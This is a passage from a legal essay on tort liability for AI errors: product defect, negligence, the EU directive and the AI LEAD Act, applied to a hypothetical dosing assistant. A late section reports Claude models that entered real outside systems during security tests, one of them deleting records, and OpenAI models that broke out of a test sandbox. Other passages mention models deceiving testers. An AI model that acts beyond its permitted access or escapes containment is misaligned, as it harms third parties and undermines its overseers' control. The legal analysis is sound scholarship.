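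It is much harder to prove that different training would have prevented the error. An expert would have to train a comparable model, which might cost more than the claim is worth, and could not say beforehand whether it would answer this particular question correctly. One possible change comes from Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise wrong answers more heavily than "I don't know", since a developer could use the same scoring in training. If a competitor had already trained a model that way, that model's error rate would be useful evidence, though the two models would differ in many other ways. A plaintiff has a better chance with a narrower change, such as removing documents with known dosing mistakes from the training data.

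If last year's version of a model reliably gave the right dose and this year's does not, the developer cannot argue that a right answer was technically impossible. It can still argue that the newer version is safer overall.

An assistant can nearly always decline to answer, so if a plaintiff only had to show that it could have written "I don't know", nearly every harmful error would be a design defect. A court therefore has to count what people lose when the assistant refuses. In the earlier refusal example, the assistant without its checker turns away 100,000 people a year and avoids 50 dangerous answers. At the assistant's usual rate, those answers would have caused 5 injuries, costing $5 million. The human advisers who take the refused questions would cause about half an injury, costing $0.5 million. Refusing therefore saves $4.5 million, or $45 per refusal, and is a reasonable alternative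 if being turned away costs the average user less than $45.

With the checker in place, only 4 injuries remain to be prevented. If the same refusals prevented 2 of them, they would save $1.5 million after subtracting the cost of the advisers' errors, or $15 per refusal. A user who loses half an hour finding a pharmacist might value that time at more than $15. The residual error rate thus depends partly on how much an answer is worth to users, and a court would need evidence about that too. A system that refused every medical question would cause no dosing injuries, but it would be a different product rather than a safer version of this one.

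### When a fix creates new errors

Retraining a model to remove one error often changes its answers to other questions. Suppose a new version of the assistant causes seven injuries a year, while the old version caused ten. Five of the seven come from questions that the old version also got wrong, and two come from questions that it answered correctly. The people injured by the two new errors can prove that the old version would not have injured them.

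The 2 victims would probably still lose. According to an official comment on section 2, preventing the plaintiff's injury is not enough if the alternative design would have introduced other dangers of equal or greater magnitude. *Barker* similarly includes the drawbacks of an alternative among the factors to weigh. Going back to the old version would have spared these 2 people but hurt 5 others, so it was not a safer design. The rule is sensible for choosing between designs, but hard on the 2 victims, who were hurt by an improvement that benefited other users. Their lawyer might do better to propose running both versions and declining to answer whenever their answers conflict. That would have prevented both new errors, but it would have required more computing and led to more refusals.

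For a general-purpose system, the comparison has to cover more than doses. A filter that blocks dangerous amounts may also block a nurse's urgent question about an overdose that has already happened. A change that makes a model more cautious about medicine could make it less useful for writing safe software, and a change to how it handles software could make it less useful for medicine. A court that counts only the kind of error at issue will overestimate what the fix achieves. But a developer should not win merely by suggesting that a fix might have side effects somewhere. The developer can test the model before and after the change on a broad sample of real questions, and is far better placed to do so than the plaintiff.

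### The malfunction doctrine and the "perfection tax"

The malfunction doctrine in Section 3 of the Third Restatement can allow a plaintiff to prove a defect without identifying an alternative design. A jury may infer a defect if that kind of accident ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. For example, if a new car's brakes fail on the way home, the owner does not have to find the faulty part.

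The doctrine relies on experience of what usually causes a given kind of accident, which makes it less suitable than it first seems for a person who has a saved transcript of a dangerous answer but no access to the model. Brakes on a new car, for example, seldom fail without a defect. Under the risk-utility test, 6 of the 10 injuries from the assistant without its checker result from a defect, while none of the 4 injuries from the assistant with its checker do. A jury could draw the right inference only if it knew which assistant was involved and what the checker achieved, which is much of the evidence the doctrine is supposed to make unnecessary.

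Geistfeld, the American Law Institute's lead drafter on AI liability, argued in July 2026 that the doctrine threatens careful developers for another reason. The Third Restatement treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. An airbag maker intends the airbag to inflate when particular physical triggers occur, so if it does exactly that and the passenger is still hurt, nothing has malfunctioned. Developers typically give an AI safety measure a goal instead, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every harm that the measure was supposed to prevent is then a departure from the developer's intent, and the developer is strictly liable for it, however carefully it designed the measure. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it falls on measures that reduce harm.

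The dosing example shows when such a tax would change what a developer does. The table gives the developer's yearly cost, including damages, assuming a court can identify the 6 people whom the checker would have saved.

| When victims can recover | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Only when a worthwhile safeguard was missing | $6 million | $4 million |
| Also when an installed safeguard fails | $6 million | $8 million |
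| After every injury from a dangerous answer | $10 million | $8 million |

Under the middle rule, the developer saves $2 million by leaving the checker out. Liability for every injury is stricter but does not create this incentive. The incentive arises when the law is strict about failed safeguards but lenient about the same harm where no safeguard existed. It would also disappear if all ten victims could recover for the missing checker based on their 60% chances, because leaving it out would then cost the developer $10 million.

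Geistfeld's argument depends on how a court describes the developer's intent. If a developer buys a checker knowing that it stops 6 injuries in 10, a court could treat that tested performance as the intended design. The checker would then malfunction only if it did worse than in testing. A court could instead say that any dosing assistant is meant to give safe doses, with or without a checker. All 10 injuries would then count as malfunctions, and the developer would again have a reason to install the checker. The perfection tax is therefore a danger on only one reading of the doctrine.

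### Warned users and unwarned bystanders

Geistfeld proposes returning to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A. He argues that it created a kind of warranty in tort, a guarantee of safe performance that the seller owes without a contract and cannot disclaim. Under this reading, a product is defective if it performs more dangerously than consumers expect. Consumers adequately warned of an inherent danger do not expect the seller to have eliminated it, so an injury alone does not prove a malfunction.

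The remedy works well enough for an adult who asks about her own medicine. If the developer tells her how often the checked assistant still gives a dangerous answer and what kinds of question cause trouble, she can decide whether to rely on it or call a pharmacist. If she is one of the 4, she knowingly took a risk in return for a quick answer. She would have a claim if the checker began to miss twice as many errors as the developer disclosed, because the assistant would then fall short of her expectations.

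It works less well for the child whose parent typed the question. The child never saw the warning and could not have called a pharmacist. If the parent's expectations decide the case, a warning to the parent defeats the child's claim. To use the child's expectations instead, a court would have to invent them. Most people who had agreed to no risk would say they expected not to be poisoned, so the developer would again pay for every injury.

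Section 402A left open whether it protected bystanders. California's supreme court extended strict liability to them in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), where a car swerved into oncoming traffic after its drive shaft apparently came loose. The court thought that bystanders deserved more protection than buyers, if anything, because buyers can inspect a product or choose another. That reasoning fits badly with a standard that a manufacturer can lower by warning users.

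A court could instead ask what safety the public can reasonably demand for both users and bystanders. That would treat the child fairly, but the court would probably have to compare precautions and their costs to decide what is reasonable, much as it would under the risk-utility test. The difficulty is greater for software agents, which can damage the property of people who have no dealings with the user. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan considers the special focus on consumers one of the distortions of products liability and would place a malfunction rule inside negligence instead.

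### The European Union's directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies a public standard of this kind. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person "is entitled to expect" or than the law requires. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Until a correction in May 2026, its wording put the start a day later, which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither this directive nor the 1985 one it replaces.

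The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the version prepared for signature, expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Its recitals, which explain the binding articles that follow, describe the test for defect as objective, based on what the public at large may expect rather than what the particular victim expects. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The same standard therefore applies to the child and the parent, and a line advising users to see a pharmacist does not rule out a defect.

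The directive is less clear about whether the 4 remaining injuries show a defect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. That wording favours the victims, but it does not make a product defective whenever it gives an unexpected answer. Nor does a better product prove a defect, so adding the checker next year would not by itself show that this year's assistant was defective.

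Two German decisions under the old directive support different answers. In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice held a mineral-water producer strictly liable for a bottle that burst because of a tiny crack, even if no available inspection could have found every such crack. In 2009 it treated the case of an airbag that inflated when it should not have as one about design, and considered whether a safer construction was technically possible and reasonable to require. If not, and if the car could still properly be sold, the manufacturer's main duty was to warn. An AI error is rare and unpredictable, like the crack in the bottle, but it comes from a design that every unit shares, as the airbag's failure did. A court would compensate the 4 victims if it followed the bottle case, but probably not if it followed the airbag case.

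Another obstacle is the recitals' distinction between software and information. Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book. In the *Krone* case (2021), the EU's Court of Justice had already held that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The developer of a chatbot could argue that a wrong dose is also just bad advice. The injured person could answer that the newspaper only printed a columnist's words, whereas the AI system produced the dose by running, and that under the recitals software can cause damage "through its execution". This answer seems stronger for an assistant built to work out doses than for a search tool that repeats someone else's web page. An agent that deletes private files raises no such difficulty, because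 the directive covers the destruction of data that people do not use for professional purposes. The directive does not cover purely financial loss.

The rules on proof help claimants considerably. Someone who presents a plausible claim can obtain relevant evidence from the developer, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. The court then presumes a defect in any of several situations:

- The developer does not disclose the evidence.
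- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, including a rule that requires it to keep records of its operation.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- Proof remains excessively difficult, in particular because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

A claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the AI system works. The developer can rebut each presumption. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, and a tenfold overdose may be similar enough to qualify. If so, the developer would have to show that an assistant with this error still provided the safety the public was entitled to expect, a burden similar to the one manufacturers bear under *Barker*.

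A developer can also escape liability through the development-risk defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The defence looks weak for ordinary residual errors, since developers publish hallucination rates and warn users about them. The German court rejected it in the bottle case because producers already knew that some bottles would crack. Courts also have good reason to reject the argument that a developer knew of errors in general but could not have discovered the specific one at issue, because it would excuse nearly every AI mistake. The defence is more plausible for a kind of failure that no researcher had yet imagined, which could also be among the most damaging.

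The developer of a hosted assistant stays in control as long as it can update the software. It generally cannot escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after launch if the defect came from an update or from the lack of one needed for safety. If a manufacturer doubles the strength of a medicine and the assistant keeps recommending the old number of tablets, the developer cannot defend itself by showing that the advice was correct at launch. An assistant already on the market stays under the old rules until a substantial modification brings it under the new ones. A deployer that substantially modifies the system outside the developer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. Neither company can exclude or limit its liability to the injured person by contract.

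EU countries had to write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. In the summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany has since finished too, passing a law on 8 October and publishing it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria had finished consulting on a draft but had no government bill before parliament. Directives do not directly bind private companies, so where a country is late, victims must rely on existing national law, which courts interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

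Countries generally may not make the directive's rules stricter or more lenient, but they have some choice over the development-risk defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden also propose wording that could make it easier to show that proof is too difficult, which the directive does not clearly allow. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament were split over bringing back separate liability rules for AI.

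### The AI LEAD Act

The main American proposal, a U.S. Senate bill called the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), combines the two Restatements. A plaintiff who alleges a careless design must prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The requirement to prove an alternative is worded almost the same as section 2(b). The bill also copies the malfunction doctrine for careless-design claims, and it treats a system that breaks an applicable safety rule as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. Leake & Andersson trace part of the bill to a model products liability act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, an organisation that drafts bills for state legislators.

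"Design" in the bill includes the choice of training data, training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning. A plaintiff could therefore propose different data or a different training method as the alternative design, and the developer could not object that only the finished software has a design. The plaintiff would still find it hard in practice to prove what the retrained model would have done.

The bill's separate strict-liability claim matters most for the 4 remaining victims. It covers a system in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse, and the developer is liable even if it took all possible care. This wording comes almost directly from section 402A. The bill requires an alternative design for claims about careless design, but it does not clearly extend that requirement to the strict-liability claim, and it does not define a defective condition. Judges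 would therefore have to choose the test. A court that applied consumer expectations could compensate the 4 victims, while one that borrowed the risk-utility test from elsewhere in the bill would deny them compensation.

In other respects the bill goes further than the European directive. It covers financial and reputational injury and emotional distress, so a shopkeeper who lost money by following a chatbot's legal advice could sue. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay in its place. But courts would assess defects as of the time of sale or distribution, and the bill has no equivalent of the European rule on missing safety updates, so it is less suited to an assistant that goes out of date.

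The bill has not advanced since Durbin and Hawley introduced it. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025 as the last action. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

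## How negligence treats a statistically inevitable error

Negligence applies whether or not a court regards AI as a product. According to Ramakrishnan, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers under existing American law. For the dosing assistant, its results closely match those of the risk-utility test, but the jury judges the company's conduct rather than the assistant itself.

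### The Hand formula

The best-known account of reasonable care comes from a case about a barge. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour with no attendant aboard, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept one there. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is careless if

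B < P × L.

Few precautions eliminate a risk, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. The dosing assistant's checker costs 40 cents per answer ($4 million divided by 10 million answers). It lowers the chance of a $1 million injury by 6 in 10 million, which prevents 60 cents of expected harm per answer, so a developer that leaves it out is careless. The second checker would cost 50 cents per answer and prevent only 20 cents of expected harm, so a careful developer may leave it out.

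The same arithmetic applies to conduct that doesn't change the product. Suppose the developer could employ a pharmacist for $200,000 a year to read users' complaints, and she would prevent one injury every two years. She would prevent $500,000 of harm a year on average, so reasonable care includes employing her. Or suppose a $100,000 test has a 10% chance of revealing an easily fixed fault that would cause $3 million of injuries. The test would prevent $300,000 of harm on average, so skipping it is careless even though it would probably have found nothing. Victims would still have to prove that the test would have found the fault that hurt them.

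Negligence also covers what a developer does after release. If a manufacturer doubles the strength of a medicine, an assistant may keep giving dosage advice for the old strength. After someone reports the error, one developer might block the answer within hours and another might take a month. Only the slower developer looks careless, even though both supplied the same assistant.

Jurors seldom do these sums. California's standard instruction tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

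### Errors that nobody could predict one by one

People are liable in negligence only for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen and avoided. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) argues that AI makes this hard to show against the professionals who rely on it. For example, a doctor's AI tool might suggest a rare diagnosis that she missed. If the tool works by finding patterns that no human can see, she has no sound basis for accepting or rejecting the suggestion. If using the tool was reasonable, a court cannot call her careless for missing an error that no doctor could detect, so holding her liable would be strict liability.

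The patient's injury is still foreseeable under existing doctrine. Courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, the risk and the sort of person hurt, and harm to a patient from a wrong diagnosis easily qualifies. Selbst accepts this but thinks it does not help, because courts would have to impose liability either for every undetectable error or for none, and he expects them to choose none.

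People can detect some errors if engineers build a model whose workings are readable. Selbst describes a hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the records was real, probably because people with asthma sought help sooner and hospitals treated them faster. The researchers could see how the model used asthma, so they noticed that its conclusion made no medical sense. A doctor who saw the same thing and still followed the model might be careless. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, she would have had no way to tell whether the link was a mistake.

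Unlike the doctor, a developer makes decisions about millions of answers at once. It cannot predict which of the dosing assistant's 10 million answers will be dangerous, but it can expect about 100 to be, and the Hand formula requires only that rate. Unforeseeability is therefore a much better defence for a pharmacist who relied on the assistant than for the company that built it.

The defence is stronger when a system fails in a new way, with no known error rate. In 2020, Selbst could still describe every AI system on the market as a tool for limited purposes, and he thought wholly unexpected kinds of harm would become a realistic problem only with more general systems. He added that knowing a system could do anything might widen what counts as foreseeable. That seems right for today's agents. As Ramakrishnan points out, researchers have already seen leading models deceive people in tests,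 so a developer could hardly call fraud by its agent unforeseeable.

Ramakrishnan cites California's AB 316, which bars defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A developer can still argue that it took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the harm, so the statute does not help the four remaining overdose victims.

### Custom, technical standards and professional care

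Other companies' practices are evidence of reasonable care, but they are not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have brought storm warnings, although few tugs carried them. Likewise, the developer of the dosing assistant cannot win merely by showing that its rivals also leave out the checker. If most rivals have installed one, the plaintiff's case becomes much easier.

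Selbst hopes that people will learn where AI systems tend to fail and that courts will update their idea of reasonable care to match. Staff at Duke University's hospitals, for example, gained an intuitive understanding of a sepsis-detection AI tool after working with it for a while. But he sees obstacles to society as a whole learning this way. Companies keep their errors secret, the same system may fail differently in different places, and the technology changes faster than the law.

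Courts could use written standards to identify which tests a careful developer runs, but not to determine how many harmful errors remain in a particular use. Selbst mentions work on testing and documentation by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body. California and New York have since required large developers to publish their procedures for preventing catastrophic harm. A developer that ignored its own published procedure would give a plaintiff strong evidence of carelessness.

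Ramakrishnan cites two law professors' papers that go further, Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) and Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Both suggest holding AI developers to a professional standard of care modelled on medical malpractice. Custom matters more in malpractice cases than in ordinary negligence, since a doctor who does what competent colleagues would do is usually not liable, even if a jury thinks the benefits of another treatment outweighed its burdens. Courts defer to custom partly because they doubt that jurors can assess medical decisions, and decisions about training a large model are at least as hard for jurors to assess.

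But the deference could protect developers from the claims that matter most. If no developer used the checker, leaving it out would be accepted practice, and all ten overdose victims could lose their cases. Medicine also has a large profession whose members can testify against one another, while only a few companies build the most capable AI models. Those companies compete to release models quickly, and many of the outside experts used to work for them. A professional standard would be safer if a body independent of those companies wrote it.

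### Ramakrishnan's case against stricter rules

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers do not collect all the benefits of their systems. Suppose the dosing assistant earns $7 million a year before safety costs and damages. Under negligence, its developer pays $4 million for the checker and keeps $3 million. Under strict liability, it also pays $4 million to the people still injured and loses $1 million a year. The developer might close the service, even though its users would then go back to human advisers and suffer 50 injuries a year instead of 4. A higher price would solve the problem only if enough users paid it.

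Supporters of strict liability answer that governments can subsidise useful services. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's reasons for disabling a particular ability. If the developer had to pay whenever somebody misused code its model wrote, it would block such code for everyone, including the many people with good uses for it. A subsidy precise enough to prevent this would be very hard to run.

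Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, raises the opposite worry in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026). He argues that negligence cannot deal with failures that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that the developer could have decided not to release the model. A release that would bring $60 million in benefits but carries a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss has an expected loss of $100 million, so it is careless even if no better safeguard exists. The dosing assistant with its checker easily passes this test because it replaces advisers who do more harm.

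Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can in principle cover a decision to release. In practice, judges rarely let juries decide whether an activity was worth doing, which economists call a question of activity levels. He acknowledges that courts sometimes dismiss such claims, but he expects them to defer less to a risky AI release than to a widely accepted activity like driving. A plaintiff would still have a much better chance by identifying a test or safeguard that the developer skipped.

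### Harm without a sale

Products liability covers harm from products that someone has sold or otherwise distributed commercially. Ramakrishnan shows that a developer can cause serious harm without doing either:

- An employee steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and uses the model to hurt people.
- A foreign government intercepts a copy on its way to an official testing laboratory.
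- The developer lends an unreleased model to an outside tester without checking whether the tester's staff can be trusted.
- The developer uses a model only inside the company, as a sales agent on public message boards, and it encourages a stranger's delusions until he attacks his brother.
- The developer gives the weights away online with no commercial motive, and the model encourages a teenager to harm himself.

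Physical transfers of this kind already happen. OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, delivered model weights to the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in locked metal briefcases.

Negligence can apply to all these situations, because people generally owe a duty of reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. That duty can include protecting against crimes by others. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's supreme court held that an organisation possessing anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Model weights that could help a criminal cause mass harm are closely comparable to the anthrax.

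Courts could extend products liability to cover free releases and internal use, but Ramakrishnan warns of side effects. Everyone in a product's commercial chain of distribution can be liable for its defects. If giving a model away counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built it into a free app might owe damages for flaws he had no way to find. Courts could make an exception for him, but each exception would make the law harder to predict.

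### Models that developers find by training

Ramakrishnan also thinks a design-defect claim can direct jurors to the wrong question even when the developer has sold the model. Developers write some parts of an AI system, such as the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, but training produces the weights. Suppose the standing instructions are faultless, but the developer tested too little and missed a dangerous tendency. Under California's design-defect instruction, jurors would consider the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design, but the plaintiff's complaint is about testing, which the negligence instruction covers directly.

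A developer may use safeguards outside the product, such as software that flags suspicious conversations and employees who review them. If an employee misses an obvious warning, the model itself may have no design flaw. The two safeguards have to be judged together because better software reduces the need for human review, while too many flags can make reviewers less attentive. Selbst shows a similar effect in doctors, who stop paying attention to software that constantly warns them about drug interactions. A jury in a negligence case can consider the software and the reviewers together, but a court in a product liability case might first have to decide whether a separate monitoring model, which no customer bought, was part of the product.

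A test based on users' expectations can also fail people who never bought or used the product. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued a company that had made the fertiliser used in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected their product claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The victims were not farmers, and the same reasoning could defeat claims by the victims of a criminal who used a chatbot that worked exactly as he expected.

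Catherine Sharkey, who favours products liability for AI, replies that plaintiffs can use a developer's choices, from cleaning the training data to testing the model, as evidence in a products claim. The AI LEAD Act's broad definition of "design" would write much of this into law. Ramakrishnan concedes that the evidence would be admissible but thinks the instruction would still distort how jurors weigh it. Adding a negligence claim might not fix this. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California court held that jurors could not find a car's design free of defects and also find that the company had designed it negligently.

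This disagreement is partly about juror psychology, and Ramakrishnan argues from the wording of the instructions rather than from experiments with jurors. A judge could probably fix much of the problem by explaining that testing counts. His point about scope is stronger, because a jury instruction cannot change the fact that the developer did not sell a stolen model. Sharkey also sees limits to products liability, arguing in a forthcoming article with Kenneth Abraham that different AI harms call for different rules, including negligence for some.

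### Agents that do what would be a crime

Negligence covers purely financial loss and emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who had carelessly approved a company's accounts owed no duty of care to a lender who lost money relying on those accounts. Ramakrishnan observes that the developer of an AI agent that cheats people out of their savings could use the same rule as a defense. A child also might not have a claim for severe distress after a chatbot drew her into sexual conversation.

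A general duty to avoid causing distress or financial loss would be much too broad. Developers might then owe damages to users who grieve when a favourite model is withdrawn, as some did when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Ramakrishnan instead proposes a duty to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. He argues that developers owe this duty partly because they made the agents and have promised governments to guard against such behaviour. He also cites a 2023 New York decision that let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who committed the fraud. A developer's connection to its agent is, if anything, closer than a bank's to an employee.

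The duty would still be one of care, so a developer that tested its agent thoroughly would not be liable for a rare fraud that no reasonable test would have caught. The proposal would also leave out many ordinary errors. A city clerk who gives a shopkeeper wrong legal advice in good faith commits no fraud, so someone misled by New York's MyCity chatbot would probably still recover nothing.

This comparison is hard to apply where a crime depends on a state of mind. A false statement is fraud only if the speaker knows it is false or does not care whether it is true. If courts assumed an agent had the necessary knowledge, every hallucination that cost someone money could count as fraud. If they required proof, the plaintiff would need evidence about a model's internal workings that even its developer may not have.

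### Inferring carelessness from what the model did

Ramakrishnan's other proposal, a behavioural malfunction rule, would make carelessness easier to prove. A plaintiff normally has to produce some evidence of carelessness before a judge will let a jury decide the case. Under this rule, clearly flawed conduct by the model would be enough. If a chatbot urged a user to kill himself, his family could reach the jury with the transcript and evidence that the chatbot contributed to his death. They would not need an expert on how the company trained the model. Such experts are scarce, and many have financial or social ties to the leading developers.

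The model for this rule is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In the classic English case, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but barrels seldom fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless. The Third Restatement's version lets a jury infer negligence when the accident is a type that ordinarily results from negligence by people in the defendant's position.

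Whether that is true of an AI error depends on how well the available precautions work. Suppose that half of all dosing questions go to developers that use the checker and half to developers that carelessly leave it out. For every 10 injuries among the careless developers' users there are 4 among the others', or 14 in all. Only 6 of the 14, or 43%, result from carelessness, so the inference would usually be wrong. More generally, if careful developers prevent a share r of the injuries, the proportion that result from carelessness is

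r ÷ (2 − r).

If half of developers have the known safeguards and all have equal numbers of users, carelessness causes most of the harmful errors that occur only when the safeguards can prevent more than two-thirds of such errors. If the safeguards could prevent 99% of the conversations in which a chatbot encourages suicide, carelessness would cause about 98% of those that still occurred. The figure would still be about 91% if nine developers in ten had the safeguards. Shocking conduct by a chatbot therefore justifies inferring carelessness only if careful developers can almost always prevent that conduct. Ramakrishnan assumes that this is true of the worst behaviour, which is plausible but needs evidence.

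His definitions of a malfunction do not measure this directly. A court could look for conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it, a breach of society's clear expectations of safety, or a departure from the developer's own specific intentions. A tenfold overdose probably breaches a clear expectation, so all ten victims might reach a jury whether or not the developer had installed the checker. Defining malfunctions by the developer's intentions also carries some of the danger that Geistfeld calls a perfection tax, because a developer that wrote down fewer goals would give plaintiffs less to cite.

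The rule has a milder and a stronger version, and the stronger one is closer to strict liability. In the milder version, jurors may infer carelessness but need not, and the developer can show them the checker and its test results. In the stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves it was careful. Suppose every victim sues, and juries find for the victim in nine of ten cases without the checker and in three of ten with it. The table gives the developer's expected yearly cost, including the checker but not legal fees.

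| Rule | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction rule, with these juries | $9 million | $5.2 million |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $8 million |

On these figures, the careful developer pays $1.2 million in damages rather than the $4 million it would owe under strict liability, and it still has good reason to install the checker. If jurors reacted to the injury and ignored the precautions, the developer would pay the same under either rule. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that his rule moves negligence somewhat closer to strict liability. He prefers it to strict liability partly because a developer facing insolvency would still gain something from being careful.

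### Models that entered real systems during tests

Several incidents in 2026 show how these rules might work when a developer has sold nothing. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had entered the computer systems of three outside organisations during security tests. In August, the company found a fourth incident in test records that its first search had missed. According to Anthropic, the same outside partner had built all the tests, which told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models.

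Products liability may not cover these incidents, because the harm came from testing, not from a model Anthropic had supplied to a customer. Negligence could apply, but the strength of a claim would depend on the kind of damage. In one incident the model deleted records, which a court might treat as property damage. An organisation that only had to pay for an investigation would have a weaker claim. Ramakrishnan notes that tort law gives little protection against an intrusion that causes no tangible harm, even where a person who did the same might be committing a computer crime. His proposed duty would cover such intrusions.

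A plaintiff would have a fairly strong argument that Anthropic was careless. Confirming that a test network is cut off from the internet is a small burden compared with the damage a capable hacking model could do, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the networks had been isolated as intended. The partner's mistake would not necessarily excuse Anthropic, since a jury could find that a careful developer would have checked the partner's work. Anthropic has since tightened its monitoring and its requirements for partners. American courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, though plaintiffs may use them to show that a precaution was possible if the defendant denies that it was.

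It is less clear whether the harm was foreseeable. Anthropic had already published milder examples of the same behaviour in earlier models, including reckless actions in pursuit of a task. But its checks before release did not reveal how serious the problem was, and it had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic could argue that nobody foresaw this combination. A plaintiff could answer that unauthorised access is an obvious risk of telling a model to hack, and that harm can be foreseeable even if nobody predicted exactly how it would happen.

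Other tests raise different questions about care. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, so a plaintiff in that case would have to show that the isolation was too weak. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access. A claim over that incident would concern the decision to connect the model and the supervision that followed.

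The malfunction rule would help the outside organisations only if the court chose its definition carefully. A human security tester who honestly believed that every target was simulated might commit no crime. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. By September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, Anthropic thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion and that its own claims about what they believed had been too strong. If the developer needed weeks of experiments to reach even a tentative view, an outside organisation could hardly be expected to prove what a model "knew". A definition based on clear expectations of safety avoids this problem, since a company can reasonably expect that another company's tests will not break into its computers.

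Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own records, starting with about 141,000 test transcripts. After finding the fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Publishing the results gave possible plaintiffs much of the evidence they would need. Ramakrishnan worries that liability of any kind discourages developers from looking for harm and disclosing it, and suggests legislatures consider extra damages for those that fail to do so. With such damages, an organisation whose systems a model had entered could recover more from a developer that never checked its records than from one that found and reported the intrusion.

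## Judging the AI against a reasonable person or a reasonable machine

In negligence cases, courts examine what the developer did, and in design-defect cases they examine the product it sold. Several scholars would have courts instead compare the AI system's own behaviour with what a person or another machine would have done, and make a company pay if the system did worse. The result depends heavily on whether the court compares one answer or a year of answers. Over a year, the dosing assistant is five times safer than human advisers, but a single tenfold overdose is a mistake no competent pharmacist would make.

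### Proposals that judge a single act

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) describes a hypothetical crane operator who mistakes the drop-off point and lands a steel frame on a passer-by. A court would ask whether he was careless. If a computer-operated crane made the same mistake, the law would treat the crane as a defective product, just as if it had tipped over, and hold its maker strictly liable. Abbott thinks this difference discourages businesses from automating even where machines are safer.

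Under his remedy, the supplier must first prove that its machine is probably safer, on average, than a person. If it succeeds, the court stops applying strict liability and asks whether the machine's act would have been careless if a person had done it. The quality of the design is irrelevant at this step. The supplier still pays any damages, because a computer owns nothing. Strict liability can also return, as it would if a carmaker predicted one death per 200 million miles and victims showed that its cars caused one per 50 million.

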